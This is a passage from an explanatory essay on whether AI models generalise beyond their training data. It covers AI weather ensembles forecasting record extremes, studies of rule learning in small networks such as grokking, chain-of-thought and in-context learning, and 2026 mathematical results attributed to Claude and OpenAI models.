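However, averaging does not fully explain why HRES did better. A single forecast picked at random from the possible futures would, on average, fall as far short of the records as the ideal average forecast. It would also exceed the ensemble average about half the time, but HRES did so in more than 80 per cent of record cases. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as its finer resolution or the data used to check it.

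Researchers usually check HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of the atmosphere that HRES starts from, and check AI models against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when the reference was the operational analyses. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that physics-based models forecast records better is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, where it depends on the choice of reference.

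The two reference datasets differ on which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

### Forecasting the chance of a record

It is fairer to judge a model by whether it gives a record a suitable probability before it happens. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 20 per cent. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 20 per cent forecast scores 0.64 if the record falls and 0.04 if it doesn't. A related score adds up the same kind of error for every temperature beyond the record, so it also measures how well the forecast predicted the severity. Both scores include the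 days when no record fell.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' severity scores, measured against ERA5, were 18 to 34 per cent better for record heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for record cold. Ten days ahead, the advantages shrank to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

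The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. At ten days, two of those three were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble for winds far beyond the record.

Wessel and colleagues tested two operational AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, on heat in the same year. Their Brier scores for record heat three days ahead were 24 and 21 per cent better than those of the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. These figures use ECMWF's operational analyses as the reference, and the AI ensembles'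 advantage was inconsistent when ERA5 was used instead. The AI ensembles also did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by smaller margins. About half of the station records were hotter than everything the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

Better scores do not always mean better forecasts of the records that happened. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat two days ahead came from cases where no record fell. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful but is little evidence that it can predict unprecedented heat. But for cold far beyond the record, all four AI ensembles were also better on the cases that occurred. There were only 203 of these, and many probably belonged to the same cold spells.

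A simple statistical correction also removed much of the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the ensemble's average and spread using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of heat records outside its range fell to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as for the AI ensembles. The uncorrected ensemble had missed many records because its forecasts were biased and too similar to one another. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

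AI models have improved tropical cyclone forecasts mainly by better predicting where the storms will go. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that WeatherNext can give an extra day of warning. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. Accurate tracks are not strong evidence of extrapolation, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds. However, low pressure and strong wind went together in their forecasts almost as closely as in ECMWF's analyses, so the models had reproduced an important relationship.

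### How to tell extrapolation from translocation

A record in one place may be normal in another. London's heat in July 2022 broke the local record, but temperatures around 40°C are common in the Sahara, and a global model trains on data from both places. An AI ensemble that gives such a record a good probability might be extrapolating from cooler days in London or using what it learned from hotter places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Conversely, a model that predicts averages may fall short of a record even if it has learned how such a record could happen.

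Researchers could separate these explanations by removing examples and retraining. They would train one copy of an ensemble model without any events of a certain kind above a chosen strength anywhere in the world, a second with the strong events removed from only one region, and a third with the same amount of ordinary weather removed. All three would then forecast every case in the test period, including those that did not become extreme. If the first copy gave suitable probabilities to events above the chosen strength, it would be extrapolating. If only the second and third copies did, the model would need strong examples from somewhere, and the second copy's success in the affected region would be translocation.

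The FourCastNet experiment used this kind of removal, and its main result still holds despite the October 2026 objections. All its versions used the same training objective and forecast the same storms, so averaging and the choice of extreme cases affected them all. Only the versions trained without strong cyclones from any ocean failed so badly. It is still unknown how the newer ensembles would respond to such a removal, because the October comparisons of global models did not remove any training data.

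A model of regional rainfall provides some evidence for extrapolation. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain. They excluded the 96 most extreme cases in their southeast Texas data, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 continuations for each. Many of the generated storms were in the excluded range. For a typical excluded case, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak rainfall.

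However, the researchers had instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model would have to predict that the storm would be extreme. They also defined the excluded range by combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so a storm could fall within it without exceeding the training data on either measure. StormGen tended to produce too much rain. For Harvey, its middle estimate for two river catchments in Houston was 268 millimetres in 24 hours, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data.

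Retraining takes a lot of computing power. One copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four specialised processors, and newer models need much more. Sun and colleagues suggest another test, in which an AI model trained on a short record generates a much longer one. Researchers could then compare the extremes in the generated record with those in hundreds of years of weather simulated by a physics-based climate model. The simulation would provide known answers for events too rare to appear in the short record.

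### A changing climate

Climate change affects ordinary days as well as record-breaking ones. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that AI weather and climate models tend to predict temperatures that are too low for today's climate. The middle of their training period was typically 25 to 30 years before the present. Adding carbon dioxide levels to a model's inputs did not fully remove the problem.

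Translocation may help if a region starts to have weather that was once typical of somewhere warmer. It helps less with projections for later in the century, because a model then has to predict how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gas levels that no region's record includes.

Giving rare events more weight in training cannot help if the data contain none, but researchers can simulate examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They produced similar results for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. An AI forecasting model could then interpolate among extremes that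 had never happened, but its accuracy would depend on how realistic the simulated storms were.

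## When does a network learn a rule?

Retraining a weather model without certain events takes so much computing power that researchers have rarely done it. With small networks and artificial tasks, they can choose every training example and examine how the trained network produces its answers. Such experiments can show whether a network has learned a rule or only compares new cases with training examples. One theorem seems to imply that trained networks only ever make such comparisons. If so, the experiments would be unnecessary.

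### Is every prediction a comparison?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a trained network's predictions have a similar form to those of a *kernel machine*. A kernel machine predicts by computing a similarity score, called the kernel, between a new input and each training example, multiplying each score by a coefficient for that example, and adding up the results.

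The proof follows the effect of each training step. Correcting the network's error on an example xᵢ changes the weights, which also changes the prediction for any other input x that relies on the same weights. To measure the overlap, Domingos takes the gradient at x, a list of how much the prediction for x would change if each weight increased slightly. Multiplying it entry by entry with the gradient at xᵢ and adding up the products gives the similarity of the two inputs at that moment. Over the whole of training, the effects add up to

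y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here b is the untrained network's prediction for x, K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity accumulated during training, and aᵢ is an average of the error signals from xᵢ. The formula is exact if the training steps are infinitely small.

Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially memorise their examples and match new inputs to them, which would explain why performance can drop quickly on inputs unlike the training data. Morel, Guo and He (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to the training methods that engineers use, and also describe predictions as interpolation of the training data. When they trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, its gradients formed a separate cluster for each of these digits, but no distinct clusters for 5 to 9.

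A weighted sum over training examples can express a rule. For example, suppose the network y = wx starts with w = 0 and is trained on a single example, where x is 1 and the label is 2. The gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so each update changes the prediction at 10 by ten times as much as the prediction at 1. Training raises the prediction at 1 from 0 to 2, so the prediction at 10 rises from 0 to 20. This prediction is exactly a weighted sum over training examples, yet the network has learned to double any number. Interpolation would have given 2, the only label in the training data.

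In larger networks, the similarity measure is partly learned, since the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. Inputs that are far apart can therefore count as similar. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be any distance apart but have similar gradients. The coefficients aᵢ and the term b also depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same ones for every input. This makes the formula much less informative, because any number can be written as a weighted sum of other numbers if the coefficients can change from case to case.

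In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) tested whether gradient descent finds a rule that the network can represent. The task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple rule is to count the outline marks passed so far along each row and fill the cell if the count is odd. A standard image network reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on shapes like those in its training set but failed on very different ones.

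Courtois and colleagues then simplified the task to single rows of 128 cells and designed a network that could carry out the rule exactly. They trained it on 10,000 rows with ten marks each, out of more than 10¹⁴ possible rows. The network learned the rule when its layers had a width of at least 8, and its error on rows with 20 marks was only 10⁻⁷. Narrower networks never found the rule unless their starting weights were close to the solution, even though a width of 2 was enough to represent it. Enlarging the filter in one layer also prevented the network from finding the rule. With extra layers, the network learned an approximation whose error grew from about 10⁻⁴ on rows with four marks to 10⁻² on rows with 20. Domingos's formula applies to networks trained by gradient descent whether or not they find the rule, so we can't use it to identify the ones that did.

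### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers can sometimes identify a rule by examining a network's weights. The best-known case involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, on which 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113).

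Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is known as *grokking*.

The trained network adds two numbers, a and b, in four steps:

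1. **It places each number on a circle.** In the simplest version, the number a is at an angle of a/113 of a full turn. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. **It adds the two angles.** If the angles are A and B, it uses the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. Passing a full turn brings the total back to the start, just as passing 112 does on the clock.
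3. **It compares the total with every possible answer.** For an answer at angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C), which equals 1 only for the right answer.
4. **It repeats the calculation on several circles and adds the scores.** On one circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Other circles space the numbers differently, so a wrong answer that is close on one is usually further away on another.

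For 100 + 50 on the simplest circle, the angles are about 318.6 and 159.3 degrees. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same position as 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

The network used five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding patterns from its calculations, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other patterns slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output scores with the sum of five cosines that the method predicts also reduced the test loss.

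Nanda and colleagues tracked the circular patterns during training and found that the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, and the delayed improvement did not occur without some such pressure. In Domingos's formula, a penalty on the weights contributes to b, outside the sum over training examples, so comparison with those examples was not the only thing that shaped the network.

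This is a clear case of genuine generalisation. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 56 is closer to 57 than to 3. Apart from the same two numbers in reverse order, the training pairs most like a new pair share one of its numbers and have a different answer, so copying one of them would be wrong. The reversed pair has the same answer, but it was in the training set for only about 30 per cent of the new pairs.

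The rule still covers only the 113 symbols in the training data. If the number 57 had never appeared as an input, the network could not have learned its position on the circles, just as Marcus's network could not learn to copy a digit that never varied.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a different kind of network, one that generates images of the answers. But networks do not always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

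### Right answers without the rule

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about language models that do arithmetic. It calls a model's reasoning *case-based* if accuracy on a test question falls when researchers remove similar examples from the training data. Removing them should make no difference to a model that has mastered the rule. The researchers trained language models further on five kinds of problem, including ordinary addition, modular addition and puzzles about numbers of chickens and rabbits. Removing similar examples lowered accuracy, so the models depended on them.

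This does not contradict the result of Nanda and colleagues, even though both studies included modular addition. Nanda and colleagues left out pairs at random, so each number still appeared in about 34 training pairs in each position, scattered among the missing ones. Removing similar cases together is a harder test because it leaves a hole in the data. A network that had learned the circle method could still add the numbers inside the hole, provided each appeared in other pairs, but the language models had apparently learned something that relied more on nearby examples.

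A network can predict accurately using a different rule from the one researchers have in mind. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces a test called an *inductive bias probe*, which gives a trained model a small amount of new information and examines how the model extrapolates. The researchers applied it to a transformer trained on planetary orbits. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations should have reflected the force of gravity on each planet.

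According to the follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer predicted orbits very accurately, but gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, even when it was the size of GPT-2 and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units of data it processes. The paper compares such a model to Kepler, who described the orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them. Kepler's ellipses are already a rule, but Newton's law also applies to falling objects and spacecraft. The probe therefore measures something that matters for new tasks, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models that scored better on it also did better when researchers retrained them for tasks that depended on the same mechanism.

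### Reasoning steps that follow old patterns

Language models often answer difficult questions by writing out intermediate steps, a process known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step could apply a general rule, or the whole chain could imitate chains in the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by training language models from scratch on letter-string puzzles.

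The puzzles used two main operations. A *substitution* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A *shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

On new strings with familiar pairs of operations, the models were right every time. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, two shifts in a row. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but reached the right answer in only 0.01 per cent of cases. In its training data, a shift in the first step had always been followed by a substitution in the second, so a model could have scored perfectly by substituting after every shift, whatever the second instruction was. This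 shortcut and the intended rule gave the same answers on the training data, much as running right always led to the coin in CoinRun's training levels.

Right answers could also be misleading. When models trained only on a substitution followed by a shift were asked to do the shift first, they always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate string. They were still doing the substitution first, and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer. When Zhao and colleagues used a third operation, for which the order does matter, the models got both the steps and the answer wrong.

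Changes in length had an equally drastic effect. Models trained only on strings of four letters got nothing right with two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or remove letters to reach a familiar length. Grouping training strings so that training covered a range of lengths improved the results, but padding every string to the same length did not. Zhao and colleagues also changed the wording of questions by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. When they changed 30 per cent of the tokens, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero in two larger language models that they had trained further on the puzzles, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Some of this drop is unavoidable, because removing part of an instruction can make the question impossible to answer.

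Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits how large the average error can be when the distribution changes. Suppose no single error can exceed B, and let Δ measure the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The average error on the new distribution is then at most the training error, plus 2BΔ, plus a small allowance for chance. If the distributions don't overlap, this limit is at least 2B, but the error could never exceed B anyway, so the theorem doesn't show that models must fail in a support gap.

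The experiments are convincing about the models tested, but those models' training data had very little variety. Training on only three pairs of operations, or a single length, gives a network little evidence that the second instruction or the length can change. The models learned the missing pair quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the data used for further training, so they were evidently capable of the task, and a few examples were enough to rule out the shortcut.

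### When variety favours a rule

More varied training can make a network switch from a specialised method to a general one. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied this switch using *in-context learning*, where a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task was a linear function that multiplied each of ten inputs by its own coefficient and added the results. The model saw up to 50 input-output examples and had to predict the next output.

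Each task's coefficients define a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained models only on tasks from a cap around one pole, then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere. The cap's size is the angle between the pole and the cap's edge, so a 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it.

With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. The number of layers and the number of inputs had little effect on it.

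In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere. But the tasks around the opposite pole are well outside the convex hull of the training tasks, so the models were extrapolating. Some generalisation beyond the cap began at 45 degrees, where the cap covers less than 1 per cent of the sphere.

When the input contained only a few examples, the specialised method was more accurate inside the cap than *ordinary least squares*, the standard general method for fitting a linear function, because it exploited the limited range of tasks. Specialising was therefore not simply a failure to learn. An ideal statistician who knew that every task came from the cap would also exploit that limit, and would always choose a task inside the cap even when the true one was outside. The models trained on large caps generalised because they had not fully adapted to their training distribution.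 Specialising also helps less as the range of training tasks grows.

The range of tasks mattered as well as their number. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. With too few tasks, the models memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded only on new tasks inside it. Generalising to the whole sphere required many tasks from a wide range. Even then, the result may not extend to other kinds of change. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed on linear tasks whose coefficients were at right angles to those of every training task, which Ord would call hyperpolation.

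Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for a similar change inside networks. Their task arranges arbitrary words in an ABA or ABB pattern. For example, a model that sees "dog cup dog" and then "pen hat" should answer "pen". If it sees "dog cup cup" first, it should answer "hat". A network that has learned a general rule should represent a word's role in the pattern separately from the word itself.

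To test whether a network represents the pattern abstractly, Li and Webb calculated the average difference between its internal activity for ABA and for ABB. They added this difference to the activity at the third word, leaving the words themselves unchanged, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. They call this the *flip rate*. A high flip rate is good evidence that it does, because the same change works whatever the words are.

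More variety produced higher flip rates in several ways:

| What Li and Webb varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of words, with two patterns | 5% with 100 words | Almost 100% with 500 words |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 patterns | 95% with 10 patterns |
| Share of words limited to one role in training | About 0% when all were limited | 98% when none were |

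The networks trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. But those trained with words limited to one role were highly accurate on new prompts from the training distribution whether or not they had a high flip rate, so ordinary test accuracy did not show which method they had learned. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so words that had only been an A in training became a B. When all the words had been limited to one role, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but those with a larger vocabulary succeeded.

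Variety can favour a rule by making the alternatives fail. In Zhao and colleagues' puzzles, a few examples of the fourth pair of operations made the shortcut fail, which millions more strings with the same three pairs would not have done. Similarly, training Li and Webb's restricted-word networks on five million prompts was not enough to produce an abstract representation. The results with larger vocabularies suggest that variety can also help when the alternative still works, since the words' roles still perfectly predicted the answer in training. Those networks probably succeeded because remembering the roles of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare the words in the prompt. In modular addition, weight decay similarly put memorised answers at a disadvantage, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

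Longer training can partly make up for low variety. Li and Webb measured most flip rates when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they trained networks with 50 or 100 words well past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. As with modular addition, a network could replace a working method with a more general one.

The type of network mattered less than Li and Webb had expected. They removed several features of transformers that might help with abstract patterns, and flip rates stayed at about 90 to 100 per cent. A simpler network without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to one another, also reached 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps. Some built-in structure may still have been necessary, because even the simpler network used the same list of numbers to represent a word wherever it appeared,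 so what it learned about a word in one position could help in another. Marcus's copying network had no such connection between digits.

### New behaviour and new structure

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured the effects of density gaps and support gaps separately. They listed about seven million arithmetic programs, each with one input and at most six operations, such as addition, division and sine. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from a program and had to write a program that reproduced them all.

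Voigt and colleagues measured how far apart two programs were in behaviour (the shape of the curve each draws) and in structure (how its operations fit together). They then chose three training sets of a million programs each, emphasising variety in behaviour, in structure or in both. All three came from the same collection, so they differed in density rather than support. The table shows how often the model's first attempt was correct.

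| Variety emphasised in training | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on varied structure | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

Emphasising behaviour gave the best result on similar tests and the worst on the others. When both were emphasised, accuracy varied little between tests, but the highest accuracy was lower. Specialising improved performance on familiar cases and reduced it elsewhere, as with the small caps of Goddard and colleagues.

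Voigt and colleagues created support gaps by training models on the 80 per cent of programs closest to the centre of the collection and testing them on the outer 20 per cent. When they defined the centre by behaviour, accuracy was 13.1 per cent both inside and outside the training region. The models could produce unfamiliar curves by recombining familiar operations. When they defined the centre by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8 per cent inside the region to 13.0 per cent outside, a relative drop of about 30 per cent. Larger models did better overall but were still less accurate on new structures.

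This drop may not be entirely due to novelty. Programs with unusual structures could be harder to write even for a model trained on similar ones, and the study does not include such a model for comparison. The same problem affects the finding that programs the models solved under shifted conditions were closer on average to training examples than those they failed on. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retrieve and blend familiar programs, but the models still solved some programs with structures outside the training region. None of the models could work through intermediate steps before answering, and results from models with two to eight layers are weak evidence of what much larger ones can do.

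### Success on one shifted test

Real language tasks don't have a list of all possible cases, so researchers often check whether a model has learned a rule by testing it on a dataset that differs from its training data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether success on one such dataset predicts success on another. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "an animal is moving" follows from "a dog is running". The team trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets and tested them on seven others.

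The results varied widely even for a single model. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 96.1 per cent on new SNLI examples, 86.0 per cent on the MNLI dataset and 49.7 per cent on the PAWS dataset, where guessing would score about the same. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, so a model that relies on shared words will do badly. Someone who tested the model only on MNLI could have concluded that it had learned the task in general.

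Accuracy on different datasets can also rise together simply because a model is improving at its original task. To account for this, Boglioni and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and used each copy's accuracy on the original dataset to predict its accuracy on the others. They then checked whether copies that did better than predicted on one shifted dataset also did better than predicted on another. For the same two datasets, such copies tended to do better on the second in some models and worse in others. The pattern was no more consistent in larger models.

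A model that passes one test on data that differs from its training data may have learned the rule, or it may have learned a shortcut that still works on that dataset. Boglioni and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets that differ from the training data in different ways. They studied only one type of task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they could not rule out that the models' original training data included some of the test examples.

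## Have the newest AI systems gone beyond their training data?

In 2024 Ord thought that AI systems still had trouble going beyond their training data. They could write songs and stories that would seem creative if a friend had written them. But they had trained on far more material than any person could read, so a story that seemed original might belong to a genre with hundreds of examples the reader had never seen. Because originality is hard to measure, Ord pointed instead to an apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science from foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models.

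By the end of 2026, such models had produced hundreds of new mathematical results, some on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Nobody knew the answers, so they can't have been in the training data, but the methods might have been.

### Faster algorithms for two old problems

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms courses takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had barely improved on either method. Computer scientists therefore hypothesised that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

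Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Any reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the hypotheses, although for a list of a million numbers the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, and the constants that the formula leaves out are enormous.

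A model that repeated the usual view in its training text would have said that no such algorithm existed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier that described both hypotheses as widely believed. Part of the case for them was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Gasarch had also believed a third hypothesis, about the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3SAT, which an OpenAI model refuted at about the same time.

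Claude's algorithm solves a different problem, which can be illustrated with people and clubs. Suppose there are two groups of N people each, and D clubs, where D is much smaller than N. Given a list of pairs, each with one person from each group, the task is to count the clubs that each pair shares. If there are 100 clubs and the list contains a tenth of all possible pairs, comparing memberships pair by pair takes about 10N² operations. Fast matrix multiplication counts the shared clubs for all N² pairs together in slightly more than N² operations, although most of those counts aren't needed. Claude's algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, which is 0.75N² for 100 clubs if we ignore constants. This running time is guaranteed only if N is at least D¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ for 100 clubs.

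Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind. They did so to argue that counting shared clubs was hard, since a fast method for it would also give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. The same conversions turned Claude's algorithm into faster algorithms for both problems and for dozens of others.

Most of the ideas were old. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply small tables of numbers with fewer multiplications than usual. Applying it repeatedly to the parts of a large table produces a tree of ever smaller calculations. In 1982 Coppersmith used an identity found by Schönhage to build a similar method for long, thin tables. The new step was to follow only the branches needed for the listed pairs. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, this would not work well with most known methods of matrix multiplication, and they had already tried similar approaches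 with other identities and failed. It works with Schönhage's identity because each listed pair needs only one branch of its own and shares the rest with many other pairs.

One of the two researchers then tested how close people had been to the result. This researcher had been suggesting the approach to students for several years, and one student had written up some unsuccessful attempts in notes that nobody had followed up. The researcher gave two publicly available Claude models the notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper with some related conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. Both models refuted the conjectures within half an hour, and a second prompt led each to the algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

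The released models could therefore carry out the approach, but they did not find it. Anthropic's internal model found it, presumably without having seen the notes. Three failures per model are a small sample, and even the prompts without the notes helped the models a lot by naming the paper that contained the right identity.

### Hundreds of papers and an unreadable proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took roughly as much computing as three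 hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful chatbot service.

The most important result in the collection concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. It states that the zeta function equals zero only on one line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread. Earlier theorems had confined the other zeros to a strip around the line. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that these zeros also stay some fixed distance from the strip's edges.

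According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof uncovered hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed all the steps. The proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, according to *The fallout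 from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

When the proof came out, nobody could locate its new ideas. Alpöge had tried to produce a version for human readers, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So although the proof is strong evidence of what AI can achieve, it so far provides little evidence of how AI does so.

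### Known methods or general rules?

One explanation for these results is that the models recombine known methods in small, familiar steps. The two proofs that experts have analysed in detail support this explanation. The 3SUM algorithm joins a method from 1982 to conversions that other researchers had worked out, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses established techniques. On this view, the models' main advantages are that they were trained on almost everything written and can try many combinations without getting tired.

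The other explanation is that the models have learned general rules of mathematical reasoning and can apply them to unfamiliar material. Known methods can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and almost all of them are useless. Choosing a promising combination, against the prevailing opinion of experts, seems to require some grasp of what each method does. The steps also have to be valid in their new setting. When Zhao and colleagues gave small language models a new combination of familiar operations, the models followed the old pattern and got the answer wrong. A proof that imitated familiar arguments in this way would be very unlikely to pass a computer check.

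The explanations overlap, because recombining methods correctly requires knowing how they fit together, which is itself a kind of rule. Ord points out that many great human works also remix earlier ones. By the definition used here, these results are genuine generalisation under either explanation, because no nearby training example contained the answer. How far the models can go remains in dispute. If they only recombine, they should fail on problems that need a concept nobody has thought of. Solving such problems would be closer to what Ord calls hyperpolation. New results alone don't show that the models can do this, since a theorem can be new without containing a new concept.

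Removing part of the training data would better show whether a model is only recombining what it has seen. For example, Anthropic could train a model on text without any mention of Schönhage's identity or the methods based on it, then give it the 3SUM problem. If the model reinvented what it needed, it would be doing more than recombining. A cheaper version would use a model trained only on text from before a certain year and test it on later discoveries. Both experiments would be expensive, and only an organisation that can train a powerful model could run them.

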